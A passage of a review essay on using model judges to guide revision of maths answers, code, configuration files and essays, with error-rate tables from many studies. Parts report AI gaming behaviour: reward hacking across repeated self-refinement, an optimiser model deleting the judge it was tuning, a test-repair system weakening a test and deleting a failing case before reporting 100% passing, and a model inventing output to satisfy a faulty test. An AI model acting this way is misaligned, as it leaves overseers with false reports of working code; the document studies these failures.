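The agent judge did about as well as the average expert, although the comparison slightly favours the experts, whose own opinions shaped the consensus. It cost about $31, compared with an estimated $1,300 for the experts. But high agreement doesn't mean much when most of the work fails. MetaGPT met only 22% of its requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have reached 78% agreement.

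The published percentages for OpenHands are detailed enough to work out how often each judge wrongly rejected or wrongly accepted a requirement. They correspond to 366 verdicts, one more than the stated number of requirements. According to the experts, OpenHands had met 157 requirements and missed 209. The judge that only read accepted 42 and disagreed with the experts 145 times, so it must have wrongly rejected 130 and wrongly accepted 15. The agent judge wrongly rejected 18 and wrongly accepted 17, so its advantage came from recognising requirements that OpenHands had met.

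### From a verdict to a repair

Zhuge and colleagues suggest that coding agents could use such a judge to fix their work as they go, but they didn't test this, and no programs were revised in this experiment. The judge's error rates don't show whether revision would work because, as Reitich notes, a verdict doesn't change anything by itself.

Before a verdict can lead to a repair, the judge has to reject the work, its critique has to name a fault, and the reviser has to act on the critique. The new version may then be better or worse. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of bad outputs and wrongly rejects a share *r* of good ones. The reviser changes a share *u* of the rejected bad outputs, and a share *s* of those become good. It also changes a share *v* of the rejected good outputs, and a share *d* of those become bad. Then

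c = (1 − a) × u × s

γ = r × v × d.

Comparing the two DevAI judges shows how much r matters. The comparison uses their error rates on OpenHands' work and assumes the same reviser for both. The reviser acts on 80% of rejections. Of the features it changes, it fixes half of the faulty ones and breaks a quarter of the sound ones.

| | Judge that only reads | Agent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirements rejected | 194 of 209 | 192 of 209 |
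| Met requirements rejected | 130 of 157 | 18 of 157 |
| Correction rate, c | 37.1% | 36.7% |
| Corruption rate, γ | 16.6% | 2.3% |
| Break-even baseline | 69.2% | 94.1% |
| Effect on work that meets 43% of requirements | +14.1 points | +20.0 points |
| Effect on work that meets 80% of requirements | −5.8 points | +5.5 points |

The judges catch almost the same share of failures, and both would improve OpenHands' actual work, which met 43% of its requirements. On better work, the judge that only reads would do more harm than good if its error rates stayed the same, which they might not.

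The formula also assumes that the reviser does not change work the judge has accepted. This is true for a single numerical answer, because the process stops once the judge accepts it. In a program with several requirements, fixing a rejected feature can break an accepted one, so the corruption rate may be higher than the formula predicts.

### Two experiments that separate the steps

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, recorded what happened each time a reviewer model rejected a solution to one of 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, attempted each problem once and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. After each rejection, Gemini read the critique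 and revised its solution once.

| | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Wrong answers changed | 32 | 24 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Correction rate, c | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Corruption rate, γ | 5.8% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |

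Gemini caught more errors than gpt-oss-20b but fixed fewer. The six-point gain with Gemini could be due to chance (p = 0.146), while the 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b very probably isn't (p = 0.0005). Llama rejected only two solutions and changed no final answers.

Gemini's self-review wrongly flagged 18 correct answers, but Gemini kept 15 of them. In one of the other three cases, the reviewer cited an irrelevant fact about triangles as evidence that the correct answer, 17, was too high, and Gemini changed it to 7. If Gemini had changed all 18 answers, self-review would have lowered its accuracy much more, to 43%.

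The data don't fully support the paper's title. When gpt-oss-20b was the reviewer, Gemini corrected half of the wrong answers it changed, compared with 28% under self-review. The sample is too small to tell whether that difference is real, as Tanveer acknowledges, so gpt-oss-20b's reviews may have led to better repairs. Capability also may not explain the better targeting. Each reviewer came from a different model family, and gpt-oss-20b may have helped because its mistakes differ from Gemini's. In addition, 16 of its reviews were cut off and counted as acceptances, so its true rejection rates could be higher for both wrong and right answers. Even without that problem, no spoiled answers out of 52 is compatible with a corruption rate of up to about 6%.

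Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, examined more closely whether the reviser acts on a critique. They used 4,181 Omni-MATH problems, with the larger gpt-oss-120b in every role. In their pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor answers it, and a reviewer approves the answer or sends it back. In the "broadcast" alternative, three copies of the model discuss a shared answer and submit it only once all three approve.

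| | Pipeline | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that led to a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False alarms resisted | 92% | 71% |
| Right on first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The pipeline scored lower even though its reviewer was more reliable. Yang and colleagues link the lower score to the executor's tendency to ignore good critiques, although this tendency also protected more right answers from bad critiques. The broadcast method used about 616,000 tokens (fragments of words) per problem, compared with 400,000 for the pipeline, so extra computing may explain part of its lead.

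Their attempts to get the executor to act on critiques had mixed results. When they required it to acknowledge each critique, it changed its answer after only 17.5% of useful ones, and accuracy on first submission fell to 71.0%. When they placed the critique directly in its working context, accuracy rose to 74.5%, but it still acted on only 22.7% of useful critiques, fewer than in the original pipeline. Acting on more critiques therefore didn't always come with higher accuracy. In a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3, far more of the useful critiques were again acted on under the broadcast method, but the methods ranked differently on accuracy.

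### What should change on open-ended work

Yang and colleagues expect their division into detection, uptake and repair to hold up better in other fields than the rates themselves, which may differ where answers are less clearly right or wrong. The formula suggests where those differences would come from.

On these mathematics problems, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, so d is 100%. A different layout for a web page may be just as good as the original, so d should be lower for open-ended work. Repairs may also be easier, since several results would be acceptable. But a judge may reject a good layout because it would have chosen another, which would raise r.

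Ignoring a bad critique will probably protect an essay less than it protects a numerical answer. Gemini could keep a right answer by returning the same number, but a model told to improve an essay is unlikely to return it word for word. This also makes it harder to measure whether the model acted on the critique, since it might rewrite every paragraph without fixing the fault.

### How well agent judges check other agents

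*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the judging step on a wider range of work. It has 155 tasks in web research, file and database management, and office software, and 516 records of agents attempting them. Each judge decides whether an attempt, or an individual item in a research answer, succeeded. For the tasks outside web research, the researchers restored the computer to the state the agent left it in, so that a judge with tools could inspect the result.

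Shi and colleagues scored the judges with F1, which gives equal weight to precision and recall. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. They conclude that agent judges consistently beat the best judges without tools, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. Tools also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file management from 69.8 to 62.7.

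For a revision loop, the separate error rates are more useful than F1. These are DeepSeek's in four of the seven categories:

| | Failures accepted, without tools | Failures accepted, with tools | Successes rejected, without tools | Successes rejected, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth web research | 20.6% | 36.1% | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| File management | 49.8% | 49.3% | 30.5% | 8.6% |
| Presentations | 11.1% | 11.1% | 54.0% | 20.6% |
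| Spreadsheets | 33.3% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 21.1% |

As on DevAI, the main benefit of giving the judge tools was that it rejected fewer correct attempts, so a revision loop would spoil fewer of them. But with or without tools, DeepSeek accepted about half of the failed file-management attempts. A loop that relied on it could therefore correct at most about half of those failures, however good the reviser was. This pattern depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, tools cut the share of bad spreadsheets accepted from 36.8% to 8.8%.

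Most of DeepSeek's mistakes on file management happened after it had used the right tools. It misread what they returned in 56% of cases and drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence in 37%. One case in the second group is a dispute about what the task meant. The agent was asked to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each where it was. The judge considered whether every copy had to move and decided that the agent's reading was "defensible". Shi and colleagues counted the judge's decision as an error because the official script required every copy to move, though a person might easily have agreed with the judge. They had tried to exclude ambiguous and subjective tasks, so such disputes are probably more common in ordinary use.

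### Tree-structured rubrics for web research

A judge needs specific criteria as well as tools to mark a long research answer. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) gives each of its 130 web-research tasks a tree-shaped rubric. The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. The branches end in yes-or-no checks, such as whether a cited page supports the stated price of a wardrobe. One component of the judge extracts names, prices and links from the answer, and another compares them with the cited pages.

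Scores then pass up the tree. If a *critical* check fails, the node above it scores zero. If all the critical checks pass, the node takes the average score of its non-critical branches, or scores 1 if it has none. Some checks depend on earlier ones. For example, if a system had to find a paper and then its first author's email address, but found the wrong paper, the judge doesn't check the address.

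This structure suits tasks with many acceptable answers, but it can make the effects of revision hard to see in the total score. Suppose someone asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The first answer stays within the budget, and three of the five pieces meet their requirements, so it scores 0.6. A reviser replaces the other two with suitable pieces, but the new set costs more than the budget, so the score falls to zero even though all five pieces now meet their requirements. That may be fair if the budget is fixed, but only the individual checks show that the revision made two corrections and one serious mistake.

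Human reviewers found that the judges in *Mind2Web 2* were correct 99% of the time. To prepare the tasks and judges, people spent more than 1,000 hours and corrected each judge's script in two stages. A system revising its answer to a new question would have no rubric unless a model wrote one on the spot, and the 99% figure is little evidence of how well that would work. The rubrics in *Mind2Web 2* also concentrate on explicit requirements and citations, which leaves out much of what makes a research report good.

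### Revision that pleases the judge

As a reviser keeps working from a judge's scores, it may become more likely to find changes that raise those scores without pleasing readers. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 human-written college application essays. A model rewrote each essay five times, following feedback and scores from another copy of the same model. Both copies had a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Human annotators marked every version against the same rubric without seeing the earlier drafts.

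With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above those of human annotators. The annotators saw continued improvement in grammar, but their scores on the other three criteria levelled off after one revision or later fell. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the annotators found that its later drafts improved.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge together exploit blind spots they share, but it seems more likely that the conversation itself inflated the judge's scores, perhaps because each draft came after a request for improvement. In their own experiment, another copy of GPT-3.5 marked each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores were close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a general weakness in GPT-3.5, this copy should have overrated them too. The gap between the judge and the annotators also became statistically insignificant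 when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Giving each draft to a fresh judge may therefore prevent some of the inflation.

Repeated revision can do harm even when the reviser isn't responding to a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a system that copied tables from documents and revised each copy over eight rounds using a judge's feedback. Average similarity to the correct tables fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on one set and barely changed on another. When the researchers repeated the test on the first set without the judge's feedback, telling the model only to improve its previous output, the loss was practically the same. The model left its output unchanged in 84% of rounds without feedback, compared with 54% with feedback. The judge's feedback therefore led to many more changes, but they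 didn't make the tables better or worse on average.

For some professional work, it is still unclear whether higher scores from a model judge reflect better work. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) reports that patent drafts kept gaining points from a model judge over successive rounds of its feedback, while gains from general requests to revise levelled off. But the judge's agreement with a professional patent attorney varied by aspect of quality, and the paper acknowledges that higher scores don't establish that an expert would find the drafts better.

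The best way to answer the objection is to have a person or model other than the judge mark the results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) did this with a single round of revision. The judge chose up to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight and wrote advice on them. A separate model then marked the answers before and after revision, and the average score rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. This is good evidence that a judge's feedback can do more than raise that judge's own scores. The evidence is limited because the marker was also a language model, and the judge had seen the marking rubric when it chose what to improve. One round also gives a reviser much less opportunity to exploit a judge than five or eight rounds would.

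Other proposals try to make the judge less likely to pass bad work. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures how often a judge passes failed work, and builds a rubric from attempts with known outcomes so that the judge is less influenced by fluent writing. Researchers can also adjust average scores for a judge's known error rates, but that doesn't repair a draft that the reviser has already made worse.

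*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for limiting what any model in the loop can do. The argument follows a problem with a system in which one model rated code from 1 to 5 and a second rewrote the judge's instructions, keeping whichever version came closest to human ratings. In an early prototype, the second model deleted the judge, and every rating became a 3. The average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the original judge's 4s and 5s. The paper recommends fixed, rule-based checks and a separation of roles, so that no component both judges the work and acts on the verdict. Persuasive wording can't sway a rule-based check, but a wrong test can still lead the reviser to make a bad edit.

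## Revising code and plans when many solutions are correct

An arithmetic problem has one right answer, and a script can test for it exactly. Mathematics benchmarks have both properties, so they can't show which one matters for revision. Other tasks can have just one of them. The date of an event that no surviving record mentions has one right answer, but there is no way to test for it. A school timetable can have thousands of right versions, and a script can still easily check whether a proposed one puts two classes in the same room at the same time. Puzzles, plans and programs help to separate the two properties.

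### Puzzles with many solutions and an exact checker

In graph colouring, a solver gives each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. Swapping red and blue throughout turns one solution into another, so these puzzles normally have several right answers. A program can check an answer just by comparing the colours at both ends of every connection. Similarly, in a planning puzzle, many sequences of moves may rearrange a stack of blocks as requested, and a simulator can check a sequence by carrying out each move.

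*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used puzzles of this kind to compare GPT-4's critiques of its own answers with those of an exact checking program. Self-critique mostly lowered accuracy, in some cases drastically, while the checking program raised it a good deal. Most of that gain remained when the program rejected wrong answers without explaining the errors and had GPT-4 try again.

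GPT-4's bad criticism of its own answers hurt its results even though many answers were correct, and an exact test prevented this. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models criticise a plan. But the advantage of an exact checker doesn't depend on the model. A checker that ends the process once it accepts an answer prevents the model from revising a right one, as the answer key did in the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised.

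An exact check tests only the puzzle's stated requirements. Unless the puzzle limits the number of moves, a plan that solves it in 40 moves passes just like one that solves it in four. For a holiday or a building project, there is rarely a simulator to check the plan.

### A correct program can change and stay correct

Suppose a function has to return each distinct number in a list once, in any order. A model's first draft goes through the list and keeps every number that it hasn't already kept:

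```python
def distinct(numbers):
    kept = []
    for n in numbers:
        if n not in kept:
            kept.append(n)
    return kept
```

A reviewer could replace the body of the function with either of these lines:

```python
return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))   # rewrite A
return sorted(set(numbers))           # rewrite B
```

Given the list [3, 1, 3], the draft and rewrite A both return [3, 1], while rewrite B returns [1, 3]. All three versions are correct, so both rewrites are *correct-to-correct changes*, which replace one acceptable solution with another. They may be worth making, since both are much faster than the draft on a long list.

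Such changes are not possible with numerical answers. Although the draft had no error, a script like Nilayam and colleagues' would record a "detection" for both rewrites if it compared the programs' text, and only for rewrite B if it compared their outputs.

The correction rate and the corruption rate still apply to programs, as long as some test can sort every version into working and faulty. The miscorrection rate, the share of changed outputs that are wrong afterwards, is harder to interpret. On mathematics questions, a rate below one half means that the changes helped. But suppose a model rewrites 100 programs, 90 of which already work. It breaks nine of those 90 and fixes five of the other ten. The miscorrection rate is only 14%, but the number of faulty programs has risen from ten to 14.

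### Looking for bugs without running the program

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) studied what happens when a model keeps looking for bugs in the same program. They chose 20 programming competition problems and 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each, some correct and some not. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, reviewed the programs over many rounds. The models saw only the latest version, with no problem description or record of earlier changes. A version counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests (23 on average).

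The models used two editing formats. In one, the model wrote out the whole corrected program. In the other, it fixed only the most important bug, by naming the lines to find and the lines to put in their place. These were the rates per round with randomness turned off:

| Model and format | Program at the start | Faulty versions repaired | Correct versions damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one fix at a time | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% |
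| Gemini, one fix at a time | Faulty | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini, whole program | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini, whole program | Faulty | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, one fix at a time | Correct | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen, one fix at a time | Faulty | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen, whole program | Correct | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen, whole program | Faulty | 1.9% | 6.3% |

Each row covers every round of the runs that began with that kind of program. In runs that began with correct programs, a "repair" therefore means the model fixed something it had broken.

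In seven of the eight rows, the models damaged correct versions at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. The exception is Gemini when it rewrote whole programs that were faulty at the start. When it rewrote whole programs that were correct at the start, its damage rate was four times its repair rate. Wang-Lin and colleagues describe the two rates as similar for whole-program edits, which fits only some of the results.

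Such rates matter more when revision is repeated. If both rates stay the same from round to round, the share of correct programs moves towards the break-even baseline, c/(c + γ), wherever it starts. With the rates in the top row, that baseline is 17.5%. If all the programs started out correct, 71% would still be correct after one round, 52% after two and 27% after five. Real runs don't follow this path exactly, because some programs reach a version that the model leaves alone. The table also shows that the rates depend on where a run began.

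Even a low rate of damage can add up. When the researchers turned randomness on and ran the process for up to 100 rounds, Gemini's whole-program edits broke only 1.5% of correct versions per round. At a constant 1.5%, 78% of correct programs would break at least once in 100 rounds.

Some runs never settled on a final version. In one, Gemini kept switching a line between multiplying by `l - k` and by `l - k + 1`, and gave a new explanation each time. (In the printed example, each explanation supports the opposite of the change it accompanies.) Other runs cycled through several versions that all passed the tests. These correct-to-correct changes could go on forever, and a developer who watched only the pass rate would not notice them.

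Cycles were more common when the model fixed one bug at a time. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can often write a given program in only one of the many correct ways. It can switch to that version when it rewrites the whole file, but when it has to patch someone else's approach, it may treat the differences as bugs. They did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, having many correct solutions could itself cause errors.

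The researchers also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that was closely related to whether Qwen judged a program to have a bug. When they artificially weakened this pattern, Qwen stopped editing. The result was the same as having no review, with every correct program preserved and every faulty one left unrepaired.

The task was hard because code alone often doesn't show what a program is for. Without the competition problem, nobody could be sure whether `l - k` or `l - k + 1` was right. The damage rates are probably better evidence of how small models perform when they look for bugs unsupervised than of how a reviewer with the specification would perform.

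### Reviewing with the task in view

*SELF-REDRAFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave models the task as well as the program. Six models wrote Python solutions to 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and reviewed them for up to 16 rounds without running the code. In one procedure, Self-Refine, the model either approves its solution or suggests small improvements. In the other, Self-Redraft, it can also decide that the approach is fundamentally wrong and start again.

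| Model | Faulty solutions fixed: refine | Faulty solutions fixed: redraft | Correct solutions broken: refine | Correct solutions broken: redraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.3% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 19.5% | 23.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.9% | 13.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.2% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 18.7% | 20.3% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
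| Qwen3-Next | 26.5% | 29.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

These corruption rates are far lower than those in the bug-hunting study, even though they cover the whole process rather than a single round. Here the models could read the problem, and most were much larger, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each difference helped.

Every model fixed more faulty solutions but also broke more correct ones when it had the option to start again (redrafting). For Llama 4 Maverick, this option raised the correction rate by 2.6 points and the corruption rate by 2.1, so redrafting beats refining only if fewer than about 55% of the first solutions are correct. For GPT-4.1 mini, the limit is about 92%. On average, redrafting scored 0.6 points higher than refining.

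A decision to start again did not always produce a new approach. Other models compared solutions from before and after a revision and tried to identify the kind of feedback given, but they identified only 22% to 55% of the cases in which it had called for a redraft. Chen and colleagues attribute this to feedback that was too vague to act on. The model may also have failed to follow clear feedback, as the executor in Yang and colleagues' pipeline often did.

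Eight independent solutions to a problem included a correct one more often than 16 rounds of redrafting produced one. This comparison favours the independent solutions because it assumes that the developer can identify the correct one. Without tests, the developer would have no reliable way to choose among the eight.

Extra material can make a reviewer break more correct programs, even when it includes a complete suggestion for the task. In an experiment by Reitich, Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 short Python tasks based on the MBPP benchmark, and 357 of the programs passed their tests. The model then revised each passing program twice, starting from the original version each time. It saw only the task and its own program for one revision, and for the other it also saw material on the same task from Mistral, another small model.

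Llama broke 28 of the 357 programs (7.8%) when given only its own program, and 100 (28.0%) when also given Mistral's material. Seventeen programs broke in both conditions, 83 only with the extra material and 11 only without it. The difference of about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 24.9) is too large to attribute to chance.

This experiment left out the 603 programs that failed at first, so it doesn't show whether revising helped or hurt overall. The extra material may have helped Llama repair some of those programs. To end with as many passing programs as it started with across all 960 tasks, Llama would have had to fix 28 of the 603 (4.6%) without the material and 100 (16.6%) with it. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the programs that still passed had changed.

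### Revising with test results

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had seven models write solutions to 164 problems from HumanEval, a set of hand-written Python exercises, and 257 from MBPP. If a solution failed its tests, the model received the error message and tried again, up to four times, until a solution passed.

Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired between 30% and 73% of the solutions that initially failed. Most of the gains came from the first two repairs. Over the full process, the models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of the cases in which a program ran and gave the wrong result. An undefined-name message more or less identifies the repair, while a wrong result gives little indication of which part of the reasoning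 failed.

As with the exact checkers for puzzles, these scores could not have gone down, because the models revised only programs that had failed. The same tests produced the error messages and decided the final score, so the experiment can't show whether a repaired program would pass tests not used in repairing it.

Some of the improvement had little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 LiveCodeBench problems at first and eight after repair. Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to mistakes in how the programs read input and printed output, which a model can easily fix once it sees an error message. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first score on HumanEval was low partly because its long reasoning text made its code harder to extract.

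To see how much the error messages themselves contributed, Arimbur compared repair with five independent attempts at each HumanEval problem, counting the problem as solved if any attempt passed:

| Model | First attempt | Up to four repairs | Five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
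| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair did better than independent attempts for two models, worse for one and equally well for one. Much of the benefit evidently came from trying again and using the tests to choose among the attempts, as Stechly and colleagues had found with puzzles. The independent attempts used more randomness than the repairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the messages.

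Arimbur also concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than independent attempts. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair used 112,000 tokens and independent attempts used 231,000. But repair stopped at the first success, while the independent method always made all five attempts. If it had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed roughly 78,000 tokens for that model, assuming that about 83% of first attempts passed and that later attempts were no longer than average. The same estimate favours independent attempts for the other three models. Error messages may still be useful for the stronger models, but the published token counts don't show that they reduce token use.

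Asking the model to analyze the error seemed to help. After two repairs, Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points when asked to reason step by step about the cause and 6.7 points when asked only to correct the function. Part of that difference may be noise, because the same model's first-attempt score varied between 81.1% and 84.1% from run to run.

### Tests that reject good programs and pass bad ones

All these results equate correctness with passing the tests. For the function that returns distinct numbers, a careless tester might require that [3, 1, 3] produce exactly [3, 1]. Rewrite B, which returns [1, 3], would then fail, although the request allowed any order. A script would record this correct-to-correct change as a corruption, and it would record a correction if a reviser then restored the original order.

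A test can also be too lax. Suppose a faulty version of the function removes a repeated number only when it directly follows an identical one. It passes a test on [3, 3, 1] but fails on [3, 1, 3]. If the tester tried only the first list, a revision that introduced this fault would appear harmless.

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks for coding agents, are too strict. The benchmark has 500 problems from real software projects and checks solutions with the projects' own tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among problems that models usually solved, because the auditors picked the ones where a bad test was most likely to show. But 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark, enough to distort comparisons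 between strong models. On those problems, a reviser can fix a program correctly and get no credit.

Ordinary tests often don't check security. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) used CWEval, a set of 119 programming tasks with separate tests for whether a program works and whether it is secure. Four open models wrote programs without special instructions, and 29.2% of the programs that worked failed the security tests. One task was to store a value in the header of a web response. A model's program did this but accepted line breaks in the value, which would let an attacker add their own header lines.

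An agent that can run its own code may still miss such problems. Al Mamun and Uddin gave 48 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 5.5. When they asked it to verify that its programs worked, 94.2% passed the functional tests and 87.1% passed the security tests. When they also asked for security, the security figure rose to 91.2% but the functional figure fell to 88.8%. A program can therefore improve by one standard and get worse by another, which a single verdict of right or wrong would hide.

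### Security checks broken during repair

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) followed this exchange over repeated repairs. They studied configuration files that tell a cloud provider which servers, storage and permissions to set up. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote files for 458 requests under various prompts and settings. After each version, one program checked the syntax and another, Checkov, checked the file against a list of security rules. The models then received the errors and revised the file, up to five times.

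Earlier studies of such systems usually reported the score of the best version so far, which can never fall. Agyekum and Santos compared each version with the one before it and looked for security checks that had passed and now failed. They found at least one in 24.8% of 4,440 revisions, but in only 5.2% under a stricter definition.

The two figures differ so much because one check can apply to several parts of a file. Suppose a file sets up two encrypted storage areas, and a revision leaves one unencrypted. The inclusive definition counts the encryption check as broken because it passed somewhere before the revision and fails somewhere after it. The strict definition doesn't, because the check still passes for the other storage area.

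Agyekum and Santos conclude that most of the apparent regressions are measurement artefacts, and they prefer the strict figure. The inclusive definition does have a serious flaw, because it would count a broken check even if one storage area was encrypted, the other was not, and the revision changed neither. But the strict definition misses real damage, including the newly unencrypted storage area in the first example, so the strict figure is better read as a minimum. Finding the true rate would require tracking each storage area, server and permission separately from one version to the next.

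The choice of definition also affects whether Gemini looks safer than Mistral. When the models could consult retrieved documentation, 33% to 41% of Mistral's runs had broken checks under the inclusive definition, depending on the temperature setting, compared with 2% to 5% of Gemini's. Under the strict definition, neither model had any. Mistral tended to rewrite much more of each file, which may have produced more files where the same check applied in several places.

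Revisions with a broken check, by the inclusive definition, changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other revisions. In 79% of the revisions with a broken check, the model had added, removed or reorganised whole components, and may have lost some of the old settings in doing so. Limiting a reviser to the component with the reported error might prevent some of this damage, but the researchers did not test that. The bug-hunting study gives a reason for caution about such a limit, because its models did more harm when they patched a program than when they rewrote it.

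Of the checks counted as broken under the inclusive definition, 37% passed again later in the same run, usually after the next revision. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first version to 83.1% after three revisions and 83.4% after four, then fell to 82.6% after five. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three. Files that passed every check dropped out, so each average covers a different set of files, and the averages don't show that a fourth or fifth revision makes a typical file worse. Keeping the version that passes the most checks would guard against a later revision that does make a file worse, provided the checks cover what matters.

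### Tests that models write or change

An AI system that can edit its tests can pass them more easily by weakening or deleting them. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) examined 300 reports from a system that writes and repairs tests for a large web application. One test required a value to equal exactly 5. After several failed repairs, the system changed the test to accept any value that was neither zero nor empty. In another set of tests, the system deleted the case that kept failing, then reported that 100% of the remaining cases had passed.

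Repairing a test is sometimes legitimate, because a redesigned page can make an old test wrong. The system had no separate statement of what each test should protect, so it couldn't tell an outdated requirement from a real fault in the application. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test requires or to the list of cases. The study describes individual examples from one company-style prototype and doesn't estimate how often such changes happen.

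Al Mamun and Uddin's own system, SecGent, prevents this by settling the tests before the program is written. A model reads the task and a list of relevant security weaknesses, then writes one functional test and one security test. In a separate call, a model writes the program without access to the tests. If the program fails, the model receives the error messages and can propose up to two repairs. SecGent keeps a repair only if the program then passes a test it had failed and still passes any test it had passed before.

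The generated tests may themselves be wrong, so Al Mamun and Uddin used CWEval's independent tests to judge the results. Each model wrote five programs for each of the 119 tasks, or 595 in all. In this table, a program counts as correct only if it passes both the functional and the security tests from CWEval:

| Model | Repairs kept | Faulty programs made correct | Correct programs made faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
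| Gemma 4 26B | 45 | 30 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 130 | 13 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 34 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 291 | 71 | 11 |

In one of the 11 breakages, a wrong test led Gemma to break a correct program. The task was to return the output of `ls -l`, a command that lists the contents of a folder. Gemma's first program did this correctly, but a generated test also required the folder's own name to appear in the list, which it normally doesn't. Gemma changed the program to add an invented entry with the folder's name, and the system kept the change because both generated tests now passed.

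Several other breakages had similar causes. One generated security test required ten bytes of content from an area that could hold only five. Another set of tests tried only one header value, which had no spaces, so it did not detect that a repair rejected every value containing a space.

The remaining 209 repairs passed more of the generated tests but didn't change whether the program was correct by CWEval's standard. Some may have altered a correct program to satisfy a mistaken test and left it correct, while others may have fixed one of several faults in a program that remained incorrect. The published counts don't separate these cases.

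Although its tests were sometimes wrong, the system rarely broke a correct program. About 430 of Gemma's 595 programs were correct before repair. The system broke one of them and fixed 30 of the other 165, for a corruption rate of 0.2% and a correction rate of 18%. At those rates, repair would improve any set of programs of which less than about 99% were correct. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the corruption rate was about 0.2% and the correction rate about 25%. These results are far better than those from repeated bug-hunting without tests.

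Most of the benefit came from fixing programs that didn't work. Of the 71 programs that became correct, 66 had failed CWEval's functional tests before repair, and many of those had not compiled. A failed build is hard to misinterpret, but the security tests were less dependable for some models. Seven of the 11 programs that repair broke came from GPT-OSS. All seven had originally passed both of CWEval's tests but failed a security test that GPT-OSS itself had written.

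## Revising essays, reports and other open-ended text

Essays have no equivalent of the failed test that can show a model its program is faulty. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that models can still improve open-ended text. It had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. The prompts included worked examples of useful criticism.

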